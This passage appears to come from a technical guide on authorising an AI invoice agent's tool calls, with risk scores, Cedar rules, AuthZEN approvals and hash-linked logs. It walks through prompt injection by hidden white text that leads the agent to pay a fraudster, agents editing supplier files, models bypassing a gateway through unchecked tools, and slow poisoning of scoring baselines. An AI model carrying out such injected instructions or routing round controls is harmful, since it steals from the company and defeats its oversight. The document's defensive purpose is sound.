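IBM's system scored only people and kept programs under fixed rules that never let them read above their level. An AI agent doesn't fit this division well, since it is a program whose behaviour can change with the documents it reads. Cheng and colleagues also wanted to use the score to grant requests the rules refused, whereas a company with an invoice agent wants to use one to catch calls the rules permit.

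Measures taken after the event are also less useful for payments. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do the damage before any mitigation takes effect. Extra auditing may deter an analyst from leaking a file, but it won't recover a £20,000 payment.

### The NIST trust algorithm

In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the policy engine, which is part of the policy decision point, uses a process called the "trust algorithm" to grant or deny a request. The algorithm's inputs include the request itself, the caller's recorded privileges, the known state of the caller's machine, the resource's minimum requirements, and intelligence about current threats.

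SecurityWeek summarises two choices in designing the algorithm. The first is whether the caller must meet every criterion or reach a required total score from weighted facts. The second is whether the algorithm evaluates each request alone or also considers the caller's recent activity. Evaluating requests alone is faster, but it can miss an attack that stays within the caller's permitted role.

Hijacking an invoice agent is such an attack, because paying suppliers is the agent's job. If the scorer checks only the £20,000 call, it finds a payment under the limit from a valid program. If it also checks the history, it could detect that this is the third new payee that morning.

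NIST does not supply a formula. *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's discussion as largely conceptual and compares 50 studies of how to turn trust into a number. Most of the work it surveys dates from 2025 or later.

### What goes into the score

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and proposed five inputs for scoring an agent's call before it runs. Applied to the invoice payment, they look like this:

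| Input | In the £20,000 call | Where the scorer gets it | Could a hijacked agent forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An irreversible payment | The tool call | No, because the bank carries out whatever the call contains |
| Resource | A payee account that is not in the supplier file | The company's supplier file | Only if the agent can edit the file |
| Context | The agent has just read an email from outside | A log of what entered the model's context | Yes, if the model reports it; no, if the harness records it |
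| Delegation | The accounts manager allows up to £25,000 per payment | The signed tokens | Not without a signing key |
| Behaviour | The agent rarely pays new accounts | The gateway's record of earlier calls | It can't edit the record, but its earlier calls are the record |

An invoice agent should be able to read the supplier file but not write to it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes an invoice agent with broad write access. An injection causes the agent to alter supplier records and then start fraudulent payments. Once the agent has edited the file, the fraudster's account counts as a known payee, so the resource input looks normal.

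Context is the easiest input to get wrong. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the surrounding software can't reliably supply facts such as a call's purpose, the decision may rest on attributes produced by the model it governs. For example, a tool call might contain a field called "reason", which the model fills with "account confirmed by phone". The scorer should not lower the risk score because of that field, since the model may have copied the text from the white text on the invoice.

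The delegation input can catch unauthorised actions by agents with valid credentials. In an example from the review, a user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a malicious message requesting a payment and forwards the request to a finance agent, without including the user's read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. A scorer with access to the whole delegation chain can detect that nobody authorised the payment.

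Surapani and colleagues also keep some prohibitions outside the score. For example, a company might forbid sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval, and no score should override that rule. The score determines only whether a call that the rules already permit needs more approval or logging. This is sound because otherwise a forbidden action could be allowed because it scored well on everything else.

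### Attestation as a gate or as a signal

Attestation can serve as a gate, which blocks the call if the evidence fails, or as a signal that changes the risk score. Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI uses a gate for the agent's software. A company can require a signed list of the agent's code and model, and if the list is missing or fails verification, the agent may not take high-impact actions. The guidance also calls for telemetry and anomaly detection to serve as signals by updating the facts used in each policy decision.

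A pass/fail gate suits evidence that has only one correct value, such as the hash of the agent's program. If attestation instead contributed 20 points out of 100 to a weighted score, an agent running altered code would lose 20 points and might still pass because of its good record. But that record is from the unaltered code, so it doesn't help predict what the altered code will do.

Evidence that varies by degree works better as a signal than as a gate. For example, the server's firmware may be one version behind, or its last measurement may be six hours old. Refusing every payment in those cases would often stop the business for little gain, so it makes more sense to raise the risk score and have the increase count most against large payments. But if the missing update fixes a flaw that lets a host forge evidence, the company should make that update a gate.

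An agent hijacked by prompt injection passes attestation as often as an uncompromised one, so passing should not lower a tool call's risk score for prompt injection. If it does, the scorer will rate a fraudulent payment as safer than it is.

### Ways to combine the inputs

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Suppose the £20,000 call scores 90 out of 100 for action, 80 for resource, 60 for context, 0 for delegation and 50 for behaviour, with weights of 25%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 15%. The total is 62. Anyone can see which inputs produced it, and a clerk can use such totals to decide which payments to look at first. But 62 is not a probability, so the company can't multiply it by £20,000 to find out how much a review is worth.

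A probability model starts from the share of all calls that are bad and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears in bad calls than in legitimate ones. The risk score is a probability that the company can compare with costs, if its input estimates are reasonable.

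A learned anomaly score needs less knowledge of fraud. Software trains on past calls and measures how unusual a new one is, which helps companies that have seen few or no bad calls. But unusual calls are often legitimate. A call to pay a supplier that has changed banks looks as unusual as a call to pay a fraudster. The score also misses fraud that looks normal, such as a known supplier padding an invoice by £3,000.

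The probability model is the best basis for scoring payments, with the anomaly score as one of its signals. The company can measure how often legitimate calls get a high anomaly score and use that to estimate the likelihood ratio.

### The £20,000 payment, scored

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose there is one bad call for every 100,000 honest ones. The payee's account is new, which happens 20 times as often in bad calls as in honest ones. The email also announces a change of bank details, which happens 50 times as often in bad calls.

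A human review costs £4 in staff time and catches 80% of bad calls. If *p* is the probability that the call is bad, a review saves 0.8 × £20,000 × *p* on average. It therefore pays for itself when:

p > 4 / (0.8 × 20,000) = 0.00025

| Evidence considered | Odds that the call is bad | Probability | Average saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% | £0.16 |
| New account | 20 to 100,000 | 0.02% | £3.20 |
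| New account and announced change | 1,000 to 100,000 | About 1% | £158 |

On these figures, a £20,000 payment with no warning signs doesn't justify a £4 review, and a new account alone doesn't quite justify one. Both signals together easily justify a review, even though the call is still 99% likely to be legitimate. At that probability, a review is worth its cost for any payment above about £505.

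The calculation leaves out the cost of annoying an honest supplier with a delay.

### When signals overlap

Multiplying 20 by 50 is valid only if the signals are independent within the honest calls and within the bad ones. Here they aren't, because a new account and a message announcing it normally arrive together when a supplier changes banks.

Suppose a new account appears in 80% of bad calls and 4% of honest ones, and an announced change in 50% of bad calls and 1% of honest ones, giving ratios of 20 and 50. If the signals were independent, both would appear in 40% of bad calls and 0.04% of honest ones, for a combined ratio of 1,000. But if every announcement comes with a new account, both appear in 50% of bad calls and 1% of honest ones. The combined ratio is then only 50, because the new account adds no information beyond the announcement.

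The true probability is therefore about 0.05%, a twentieth of the earlier answer. Reviewing the £20,000 payment still saves £8 and costs £4. But the smallest payment worth reviewing rises from £505 to about £10,000, so a company that trusted the first calculation would waste money reviewing payments between those amounts.

Cheng and colleagues recommend sorting the factors into small groups, calculating the joint probability within each group, and assuming independence only between groups. For the invoice agent, all the factors that follow from a change of bank belong in one group. Whether the email came from the supplier's usual mail server might go in another, although a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email account would pass that check.

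### Ten bad calls in a million

Suppose a bank scores a million calls from its customers' agents, and ten of the calls are bad. Even a scorer that flags 90% of bad calls and only 1% of legitimate ones would produce nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 would be real.

A detector with figures like these can still be useful. Reviewing all the alerts at £4 each costs about £40,000. If each bad call would cost £20,000 and reviewers catch 80% of the nine, they prevent £144,000 in losses.

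The 80% catch rate is the least reliable number, because reviewers who see more than a thousand honest payments for each fraud will probably start approving by habit. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead to mechanical approval. If the catch rate falls below about 22%, the reviews cost more than they save.

The clerk at the invoice company faces the same ratio of false to real alerts, but gets fewer of both. With 40 payments a day, or about 10,000 a year, she gets around two false alerts a week. At the same rate of fraud, she would wait eleven years on average for her first real alert. By then she would probably no longer be reading the alerts carefully.

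Cutting false alarms helps more than improving detection. If the bank's scorer flagged 0.1% of honest calls instead of 1%, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would find one more fraud and leave the number of false alerts unchanged.

### Microsoft's trust score for agents

*AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit team, gives a complete algorithm for scoring the agent rather than the individual call. Most of the numbers below are defaults that a company can change.

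1. A new agent starts with 500 points out of 1,000.
2. Software sends signals between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) in five categories: policy compliance (25% of the weight), security (25%), output quality (20%), efficient use of resources (15%) and dealings with other agents (15%).
3. Each signal updates its category through a moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.1. In the usual form of that average, the new signal counts for a tenth and the old score for nine tenths.
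4. The total falls by 2 points for every hour since the last positive signal, though never below 100. A positive signal adds 5 points.
5. A harmful event takes 100 points off the agent if its severity is 1. It also takes a smaller amount off agents that have worked with it, up to two steps away.
6. The software compares the agent's actions in the last hour with those of the previous 30 days and raises an alert if the mix has changed too much.
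7. An agent with 500 points or more may generally act. Below 400 it triggers warnings, and below 300 it loses its credentials.

Suppose the total is a weighted sum, as the weights imply, and the invoice agent scores 80% in every category, for a total of 800. If its policy compliance then drops to zero and stays there, the total falls to 600, which still lets it act. Good output and efficient use of memory make up for breaking every rule, which is the usual fault of weighted sums.

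Inactivity can lower an agent's score more than misconduct. An agent with 600 points that finishes at 5 p.m. on Friday and resumes at 9 a.m. on Monday loses 128 points in between. It returns with 472, below the level for acting, and needs six positive signals to recover.

The comparison in step 6 uses a standard measure called KL divergence, where *p* is an action's share of the last hour and *q* its share of the earlier period:

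KL = sum over all actions of p × ln(p / q)

The default alert threshold is 0.5. Suppose the invoice agent's actions are normally 60% reading emails, 30% opening PDFs and 10% making payments. In a busy hour at month-end they are 20%, 20% and 60%. The result is 0.77, so a legitimate payment run raises an alert. The fraudulent £20,000 payment raises no alert, because it adds only one payment to an ordinary hour and hardly changes the mix.

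Two details need attention before anyone uses the scheme for money. The specification requires denial whenever a trust check fails, yet a failed score lookup returns the default of 500, which is high enough for an agent to act. An agent whose score has fallen to 350 could therefore regain its permissions because the score database is down. The second problem is that when two agents authenticate each other, the replying agent reports its own trust score. Whoever implements the check should use the registry's record instead.

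Attestation is only an optional check that a company can require before an agent joins the registry. The score does not depend on the payee or the amount, so an agent has the same score whether it pays the water company £12 or a stranger £20,000. The score cannot serve as a call's risk score, but it can supply the behaviour input when used as Microsoft intends, in the conditions of a separate policy engine.

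### Why AIVSS is not a score for calls

OWASP publishes another score for agents, AIVSS, which reached version 0.8 in 2026. It rates the severity of a weakness in an agent so that engineers know what to fix first. It starts from CVSS, the standard severity rating for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

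AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. The threat multiplier reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, and the mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the agent's PDF reader has a flaw with a CVSS rating of 7.0. The agent's factors add up to 5, and someone has published a working exploit, which sets the threat multiplier at 0.97. The uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.46, so without mitigation the flaw scores 8.5. That score is a good reason to patch the reader this week, but it is the same for every invoice the agent pays, because the formula has no input that describes a particular call.

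The scores also can't be used in the calculation for the £20,000 payment. OWASP warns that the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10, and that nobody should average the scores. Multiplying a score by a sum of money would be meaningless for the same reason.

### Harm in small payments

Scoring each call separately lets an attacker split the harm across many calls. At a 1% probability of fraud, a review is worth its cost only for invoices above £505, so the fraudster can send 40 invoices for £500 each. Reviewing any one of them would save £3.96 on average and cost £4, so the rule allows them all without review and the company loses the same £20,000.

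The scorer should therefore use the total paid to an account over, say, the last 30 days, including the pending payment. The second £500 then brings the total to £1,000 and triggers a review. The total has to cover every copy of the agent, or the fraudster can spread the invoices among them. A second total across all new accounts would catch someone who opens several.

A risk budget works in a similar way, but the version that Cheng and colleagues proposed counts only the risk above the soft boundary. Requests below the boundary use none of the budget, however often someone repeats them. A budget for an agent should count the expected loss of every call.

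A running total is harder to keep for information than for money. An assistant that is allowed to read calendar entries, locations, emails and contacts might combine them to infer a relationship that none of them shows alone. Surapani and colleagues count limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. They list possible approaches, including query budgets and labels that follow the data, but regard none as settled.

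### Poisoned baselines

A patient attacker can try to manipulate any score that learns from past behaviour. In the AgentMesh scheme, 80 positive signals at 5 points each raise a new agent's score from 500 to 900, the highest tier, if decay is ignored. A fraudster could help raise an agent's score by sending small, harmless invoices for months, if the company's software counts each correct payment as good conduct.

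The probability model has the same weakness. A run of small, real invoices from new accounts could raise the share of legitimate calls that involve a new payee from 4% to 20%. The likelihood ratio for that signal would then fall from 20 to 4, and a large fraudulent invoice that followed would receive a lower risk score.

The company can defend itself by training the scorer only on payments that somebody has confirmed, for instance after the supplier acknowledges receipt. It can also keep an old baseline and compare the new one with it to detect slow changes. Both defences make the scorer slower to adapt when the business takes on many new suppliers, which will cause some extra false alarms.

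### A language model as the scorer

A second language model could read the email, the invoice and the proposed payment, then rate the risk. It might detect things that fixed signals miss, such as a sudden change in a supplier's tone or a sum that doesn't match the order.

However, the white text that fooled the first model also reaches the second, and the fraudster can add a line addressed to it. Two models may also share a weakness, which would make them a poor check on each other. Surapani and colleagues object more broadly to relying on models for enforcement, because a model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and it produces no audit evidence of a policy decision.

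Because of these problems, the scoring model should have a limited role. It can receive the extracted fields (payee, amount, age of the account) instead of the full email, though it then loses most of its advantage over fixed signals. If it does read the email, the company should let its answer raise the risk score but never lower it. A warning may be useful evidence, but the model may report low risk only because the injection that fooled the agent fooled the scoring model too.

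A model's stated probability also needs testing, like any other. If the model outputs "2% risk", the company should treat that as a signal and measure how often the same output appears on honest calls, instead of putting 0.02 straight into the formula.

### Getting the probabilities right

A risk score is calibrated if about one in a hundred of the calls scored at 1% turn out to be bad. Surapani and colleagues describe calibration as the key open question in scoring agents' tool calls. They want evaluations to report false denials, delay and the burden on approvers, as well as attacks stopped. They cite AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary agent tasks with injected instructions, as a useful precedent.

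The published schemes don't show whether their risk scores are accurate. Microsoft's specification sets its weights and thresholds without reporting a test of them. OWASP describes its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional until organisations report data from real deployments. The experiments described earlier, on measuring agents' set-up and behaviour, counted attacks stopped or detected. Those counts are useful, but they don't show whether a stated risk of 1% matches the actual risk.

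A company can measure some of the inputs itself. It has plenty of legitimate calls, so scoring them for a few weeks without acting on the results will show how often each signal appears in them. Staged attacks can show how often the signals appear in bad calls, at least for attacks the testers think of. The prior odds are harder to measure because an agent that makes 10,000 payments a year would make one bad call a decade at the rate assumed here. The company will have to get that figure from its bank or insurer.

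It can still check how much a mistake would matter. For the £20,000 payment, with a review that costs £4:

| Prior odds of a bad call | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability | Average saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 | 1,000 | About 1% | £158 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | £16 |
| 1 to 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | £8 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.005% | £0.80 |

The review is worthwhile in every case except the last. Overstating the prior tenfold or treating the two overlapping signals as independent would not by itself change the decision on this payment, but making both mistakes would.

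## Turning the score into a decision and enforcing it

The £20,000 payment has about a 0.05% chance of being fraudulent. The policy decision point has to turn that estimate into a decision that the agent must not be able to bypass.

### The order of the checks

```
decide(call):
    if identity, signature or delegation is invalid:   REFUSE
    if an operator has stopped this agent:             REFUSE
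    if any prohibition matches:                        REFUSE
    if no permission matches:                          REFUSE

    p = probability that the call is bad
    choice = cheapest of ALLOW, NARROW, STEP-UP, REFUSE
    if choice is STEP-UP and an approval covers exactly this call:
        ALLOW
    otherwise: return choice
```

The score is used only after the four fixed checks, so no value of *p* can allow a prohibited call. Prohibitions don't depend on probability. If the law forbids paying a sanctioned account, for example, the payment is illegal even when the invoice is real. A high score can still cause a permitted call to be refused.

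The second check is a kill switch. Oswal and Cadeddu consult theirs on every request, so it stops an agent at its next action rather than when its credential expires.

The fourth check refuses any action that nobody has explicitly permitted. This matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because a model may attempt actions its developers never thought of. Oswal and Cadeddu record refused attempts so that an operator can decide whether to define the action. They keep one row per type of action, since a refused agent tends to keep retrying and could otherwise fill the table. They store parameter names but not values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

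*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs its checks in a similar order but without a score. It checks the signature on the user's message, then whether the user's role may use the tool, then the arguments, and finally a rate limit. Refused calls don't count towards the limit, so an attacker can't use it up by sending requests that will be refused.

To choose between the four outcomes, the decision point compares their expected costs. Suppose, as before, that a review costs £4 and catches 80% of bad calls. If the decision point refuses, somebody in finance makes the payment by hand after phoning the supplier. Say this takes £50 of staff time and catches every fraud. For a £20,000 payment:

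| Probability that the call is bad | Cost of allowing | Cost of step-up | Cost of refusing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | £0.20 | £4.04 | £50 | Allow |
| 0.05% | £10 | £6 | £50 | Step-up |
| 1% | £200 | £44 | £50 | Step-up |
| 5% | £1,000 | £204 | £50 | Refuse |

Step-up is cheapest between about 0.025% and 1.15%. These figures are illustrative, but the upper limit is worth calculating because above it, the frauds that a quick review misses cost more than doing the job by hand.

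Narrowing means allowing a smaller call than the agent asked for. It works well when part of the request is useful by itself. An agent that asks to read a whole mailbox, for instance, may need only the invoices folder. Paying £500 of the £20,000 would limit the loss, but the supplier would still be owed £19,500. A better way to narrow that request is to let the agent draft the transfer for someone else to release.

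### The rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon, and Oswal and Cadeddu use it in their system. It refuses every request unless a *permit* rule matches, and a single matching *forbid* rule overrides any number of permits. These rules cover the invoice agent:

```
// Ordinary permission
permit (
  principal == Agent::"spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_supplier",
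  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 25000 };

// Absolute prohibition: the account must have passed sanctions screening
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless { resource has screened && resource.screened };

// Risk: block if a review would save more than £4, unless approved
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
unless {
  (context has reviewSaving && context.reviewSaving <= 4) ||
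  (context has approvedCall && context has thisCall &&
   context.approvedCall == context.thisCall)
};
```

The score appears only in a forbid rule, so a low score can't give the agent any permission it doesn't already have. A fourth rule would refuse payments above the 1.15% line, even if they had been approved.

The repeated *has* tests prevent a missing fact from disabling a forbid rule. Cedar ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error, for example because a fact is missing. An error in a permit rule is safe because the call loses its permission, but an error in a forbid rule removes the prohibition. If the last rule read "forbid when reviewSaving is above 4" and the scorer sent nothing, Cedar would skip the rule and the payment would go through, whereas the rule as written makes the payment wait for approval.

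Cedar can decide only allow or deny, but it also reports which rules determined the decision. If the risk rule is the only one blocking the payment, the decision point can infer that an approval would be enough. Open Policy Agent, another widely used policy engine, can return a structured answer such as "step-up" directly.

### The request and the answer

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for questions to a decision point, so that a company can buy its gateway and its policy engine from different suppliers. The standard comes from the AuthZEN group at the OpenID Foundation, which publishes identity standards. Each request has a subject, an action and a resource, plus an optional context:

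```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "workload",
                "id": "spiffe://acme.example/finance/invoice-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "pay_supplier" },
  "resource": { "type": "bank_account", "id": "new-account" },
  "context":  { "onBehalfOf": "accounts-manager",
                "amount": 20000,
                "thisCall": "sha-256:4be1..." }
}
```

The last value is a hash of the payment's destination and contents. Before it evaluates the rules, the decision point adds the score, the screening result and any approval. It then answers:

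```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "approval_required",
               "approver": "accounts-manager",
               "callToApprove": "sha-256:4be1..." }
}
```

The decision can only be true or false, so a request for step-up is a refusal that includes instructions. This is safer than answering "true, but get approval first", because a gateway that couldn't interpret the instruction might still make the payment. The standard allows a gateway to reject an answer it can't fully interpret but doesn't require it to. Narrowing can work the same way, with a refusal that specifies the smaller call the agent may send.

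Gazitt and colleagues let implementers decide what goes in the answer's context, and the field names above are invented. Products from two suppliers may therefore both treat a payment as refused but differ on how to get it approved.

The standard also lets a gateway request decisions on many calls in one message, which suits a month-end payment run. But the decision point may evaluate each call independently and in parallel, so forty £500 payments to one new account could each pass unless the policy keeps a running total.

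Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling tools. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard mapping from an MCP call to an AuthZEN request, so that the gateway can check the parameters before the tool runs. In the example in the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the request takes the customer number from the tool call and the agent's name from the agent's token.

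Such a mapping should take the amount and payee from the tool call, because the bank will act on those values. It must not take the caller's identity from the tool call, because a hijacked model could then choose its own identity. Cerbos, a policy-engine vendor that helped write the draft, says in *MCP authorization standards* that a refusal is returned as a protocol error, so the tool cannot run.

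### What the approver must see

The refusal at 10:02 triggers a request to the accounts manager's phone. She needs to see the amount, the invoice number, the new account and the old account it would replace. Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorisation decision depends on who delegated the authority and on where the content behind a call came from, so the screen should also show that an external email prompted the payment.

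The gateway should build this screen from the tool call and the company's own records. If the agent's model writes the summary, the white text on the invoice can make it read "routine payment to an existing supplier". The supplier's phone number should also come from the supplier file, because the number in the email may belong to the fraudster. If she doesn't phone, she is judging the same email that the agent read, and her approval adds little.

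*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out a draft procedure for seeking approval after a refusal. The original refusal stands, and the decision point evaluates the call again after the approval. If the accounts manager approves at 10:25 but the bank put the new account on a fraud list at 10:15, the second evaluation can still refuse the payment. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation announced this profile and the MCP mapping as working group drafts.

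The number of requests depends on the rule. For a company with 10,000 payments a year and the signal rates assumed earlier:

| When the company asks for approval | Requests to the approver |
|---|---|
| Every payment | 40 a working day |
| Every payment to a new account | About 8 a week |
| Only when an email announces a change of bank details | About 2 a week |

OWASP's draft would have required the top row, but phoning 40 suppliers a day is unrealistic. Surapani and colleagues base their warning about mechanical approval on judgement rather than measurement. Kodathala's gateway returns only allow or deny, so its tests did not involve an approver.

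A company can measure how often its approvers catch fraud by planting fake requests, which the gateway blocks even if somebody approves them. One a fortnight gives 26 results a year, enough to estimate a true catch rate of 80% to within about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough because reviewing a payment like the £20,000 one is worth at least £4 unless the catch rate falls below 40%. The tests also give approvers some practice at spotting fraud.

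Another way to reduce the number of requests is to approve the account once, add it to the supplier file, and let later payments through under a limit. But one mistaken approval then puts every later payment at risk, so the limit should start low.

### Between the check and the payment

Some time passes between the decision and the payment, and a hijacked agent could use it to change the account number. The approval therefore has to cover one exact call:

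1. The gateway hashes the payment's host, method, path and body.
2. The approval contains that hash, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The agent sends the payment again at 10:26. Its first signature expired at 10:02:30 and its access token at 10:10, so it needs new ones. This is why the hash leaves out tokens and signatures.
4. The gateway hashes the new request and compares it with the approval. It marks the number as used and forwards exactly the bytes it hashed.

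If the agent changes the account, the hash no longer matches. If it sends the approved payment twice, the gateway finds that the number has been used.

The gateway and the bank must also read the bytes the same way. Kodathala's gateway puts fields in a fixed order and removes spaces before hashing, so harmless differences don't cause refusals. A payment with two fields named "account" is more dangerous. The gateway's software might read the first, which holds the supplier's old account, while the bank's software reads the last, which holds the fraudster's. The hash would still match in both places, so the gateway should reject any request with a repeated field.

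Two of the published designs don't enforce the decision themselves in their basic form. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict, and the software that runs the agent then sends the call. Oswal and Cadeddu's agent also asks for a decision and then carries it out itself. An attacker who takes over the agent's code can therefore ask about one payment and make another. Kodathala offers an optional mode in which the gateway forwards the call itself, and a company should use something like it for payments.

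A hash of the call doesn't help when the facts behind the decision change but the call stays the same. Suppose the running total for a new account leaves room under the limit for one more £500 payment, and two copies of the agent each request one at the same moment. If the gateway checks both requests before it records either, both pass. The gateway should reserve the £500 in the same operation that checks the total, and release it if the payment fails.

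### The log entry

Suppose the accounts manager phones the supplier and learns that it hasn't changed banks. She rejects the request and the agent never pays. The log now has one entry for the refusal at 10:02 and another for her rejection. The first might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213, at 10:02:01 |
| Program and person | The invoice agent, for the accounts manager |
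| Call | £20,000 to the new account; hash 4be1… |
| Rules | Version 31 |
| Score | 0.05%; a review would save £8 |
| Decision | Refused: approval required |
| Previous entry's hash | 90ac… |
| This entry's hash | d27f… |

The version number is there because the rules will change. Oswal and Cadeddu link each record to the definition that applied at the time, so that an investigator doesn't judge an old decision by new rules.

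The hashes link the entries, much as a TPM links its measurements:

entry hash = H(previous entry's hash || number || contents)

If somebody edits an entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. In Kodathala's version, the gateway can also delete personal data by erasing the encrypted details of an old call while keeping the entry, and the chain still verifies.

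An administrator who controls the whole database could rewrite every entry and recalculate all the hashes. To detect this, the company can regularly copy the latest hash to a system the administrator can't change. Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry and let customers export the log and check it with a separate tool. A customer with an old export could then prove that someone had later rewritten the log.

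### Six places to enforce the decision

| Place | What it can see | How a call gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | The tool call and the conversation behind it | An attacker who takes over the process also controls the check |
| In the operating system around the agent | Files, programs and network addresses, but not the encrypted payment | The agent misuses an address it is allowed to contact |
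| In a proxy on the agent's machine | The full tool call and the agent's identity | An intruder controls the machine, or the agent connects directly |
| In a gateway on a separate machine | The full tool call, and calls from every copy of the agent | The agent has another tool or credential that reaches the bank |
| At the authorisation server, when it issues a token | Who wants access, and to which service; the payment only if the token request describes it | The agent reuses a token it already has, or uses an API key |
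| Inside the bank's payments service | The final amount and payee, and the bank's records on the account | The call carries valid credentials and stays within its limits |

The agent's own process has the most information about why the model is trying to make a payment, but it is also the easiest place for an attacker to interfere. Although every payment must go through the bank, the bank doesn't have the email or the supplier file.

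For the invoice agent, the best arrangement is a gateway on a separate machine plus a check at the bank. The gateway can compare the account with the supplier file, and an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can't edit the gateway's rules.

The gateway works only if every payment passes through it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in command, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest: using a script to scan the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, restricting the agent's network access to the gateway, or keeping all the passwords and keys in the gateway so that a tool that bypasses it cannot log in.

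The strongest remedy needs adapting here because the invoice agent signs payments with a key on its own machine. The company could ask the bank to accept a payment only if the gateway has also signed it.

### Tests of aiAuthZ and similar systems

Kodathala took eight attacks from a published record of real agent failures and ran each one five times on 15 language models, with different randomness settings. A model counted as attempting an attack if it made the dangerous call in at least one of the five runs. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused four, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three. The gateway blocked all 44 attempts, a total that includes one model that faced only half the attacks.

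That result was close to guaranteed, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the agent's owner and the test treated every caller as somebody else. The test does show that the policy gave the same protection whether the model was careless or careful. A content filter did worse, flagging only four of the same eight attacks, because they read like ordinary requests.

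The more relevant test for the invoice agent used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition. "Spotlighting" is a defence that marks outside text so the model treats it as data.

| Model | Measure | No defence | Spotlighting | aiAuthZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed, no attack | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| | Tasks completed under attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
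| Gemini 3 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Tasks completed, no attack | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| | Tasks completed under attack | 60% | 70% | 40% |

No attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so the gateway had none to prevent. It did block seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut completed tasks from 100% to 80%.

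Both results came from one rule, a list of known payees. It would refuse the £20,000 payment whether the supplier had changed banks or a fraudster had written the email. A company that used this rule to trigger a step-up instead would keep most of the protection and could still pay the honest supplier.

Identity made no difference in the banking test, because the injected text and the real user share one identity. It did matter in a comparison on nine of the recorded failures, where the full design blocked all nine, rules about arguments alone blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five cases that the argument rules missed, an attacker impersonated the owner and asked for something the owner could legitimately do. Kodathala imitated the rival designs instead of running their software, so the results are better evidence about the techniques than about the products.

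Even that benefit would be small for the invoice agent. In aiAuthZ, a tool call must follow soon after a signed message from a user, and the call runs with that user's permissions. The invoice agent starts work when an email arrives, so the company would have to set up a system account to send the signed messages. An injected instruction would then run with that account's permissions.

Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, including policy evaluation and database writes but not the network trip to a separate machine, which will usually take longer. According to Kodathala, Open Agent Passport, a similar 2026 system that looks up its rules in a cloud registry, reports a median of 53 milliseconds and no successful attacks in 879 attempts during a live bounty with a restrictive policy. Both delays are short compared with the model calls in Kodathala's tests, which took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

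Progent, from 2025, has rules similar to aiAuthZ's but runs inside the agent's process. Developers write limits for each tool in a special-purpose language, and Progent checks every call against them. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, applies written access rules to MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents. Surapani and colleagues cite its finding that these servers often run with broad access to the machine. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with Progent on the same benchmark, so it is unclear whether checking calls on another machine stops more attacks than checking them against the same rules inside the agent's process.

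None of these three systems bases its decisions on attested workload identity or a risk score. Oswal and Cadeddu do combine attested identity with a Cedar decision on every action, but they don't use a risk score. Their design is in private pilots, and they report no measured results.

### Microsoft decides when it issues a token

Microsoft's Conditional Access for agents uses a risk level. It is part of Entra ID, which issues access tokens for Microsoft's cloud and for other systems a company connects to it.

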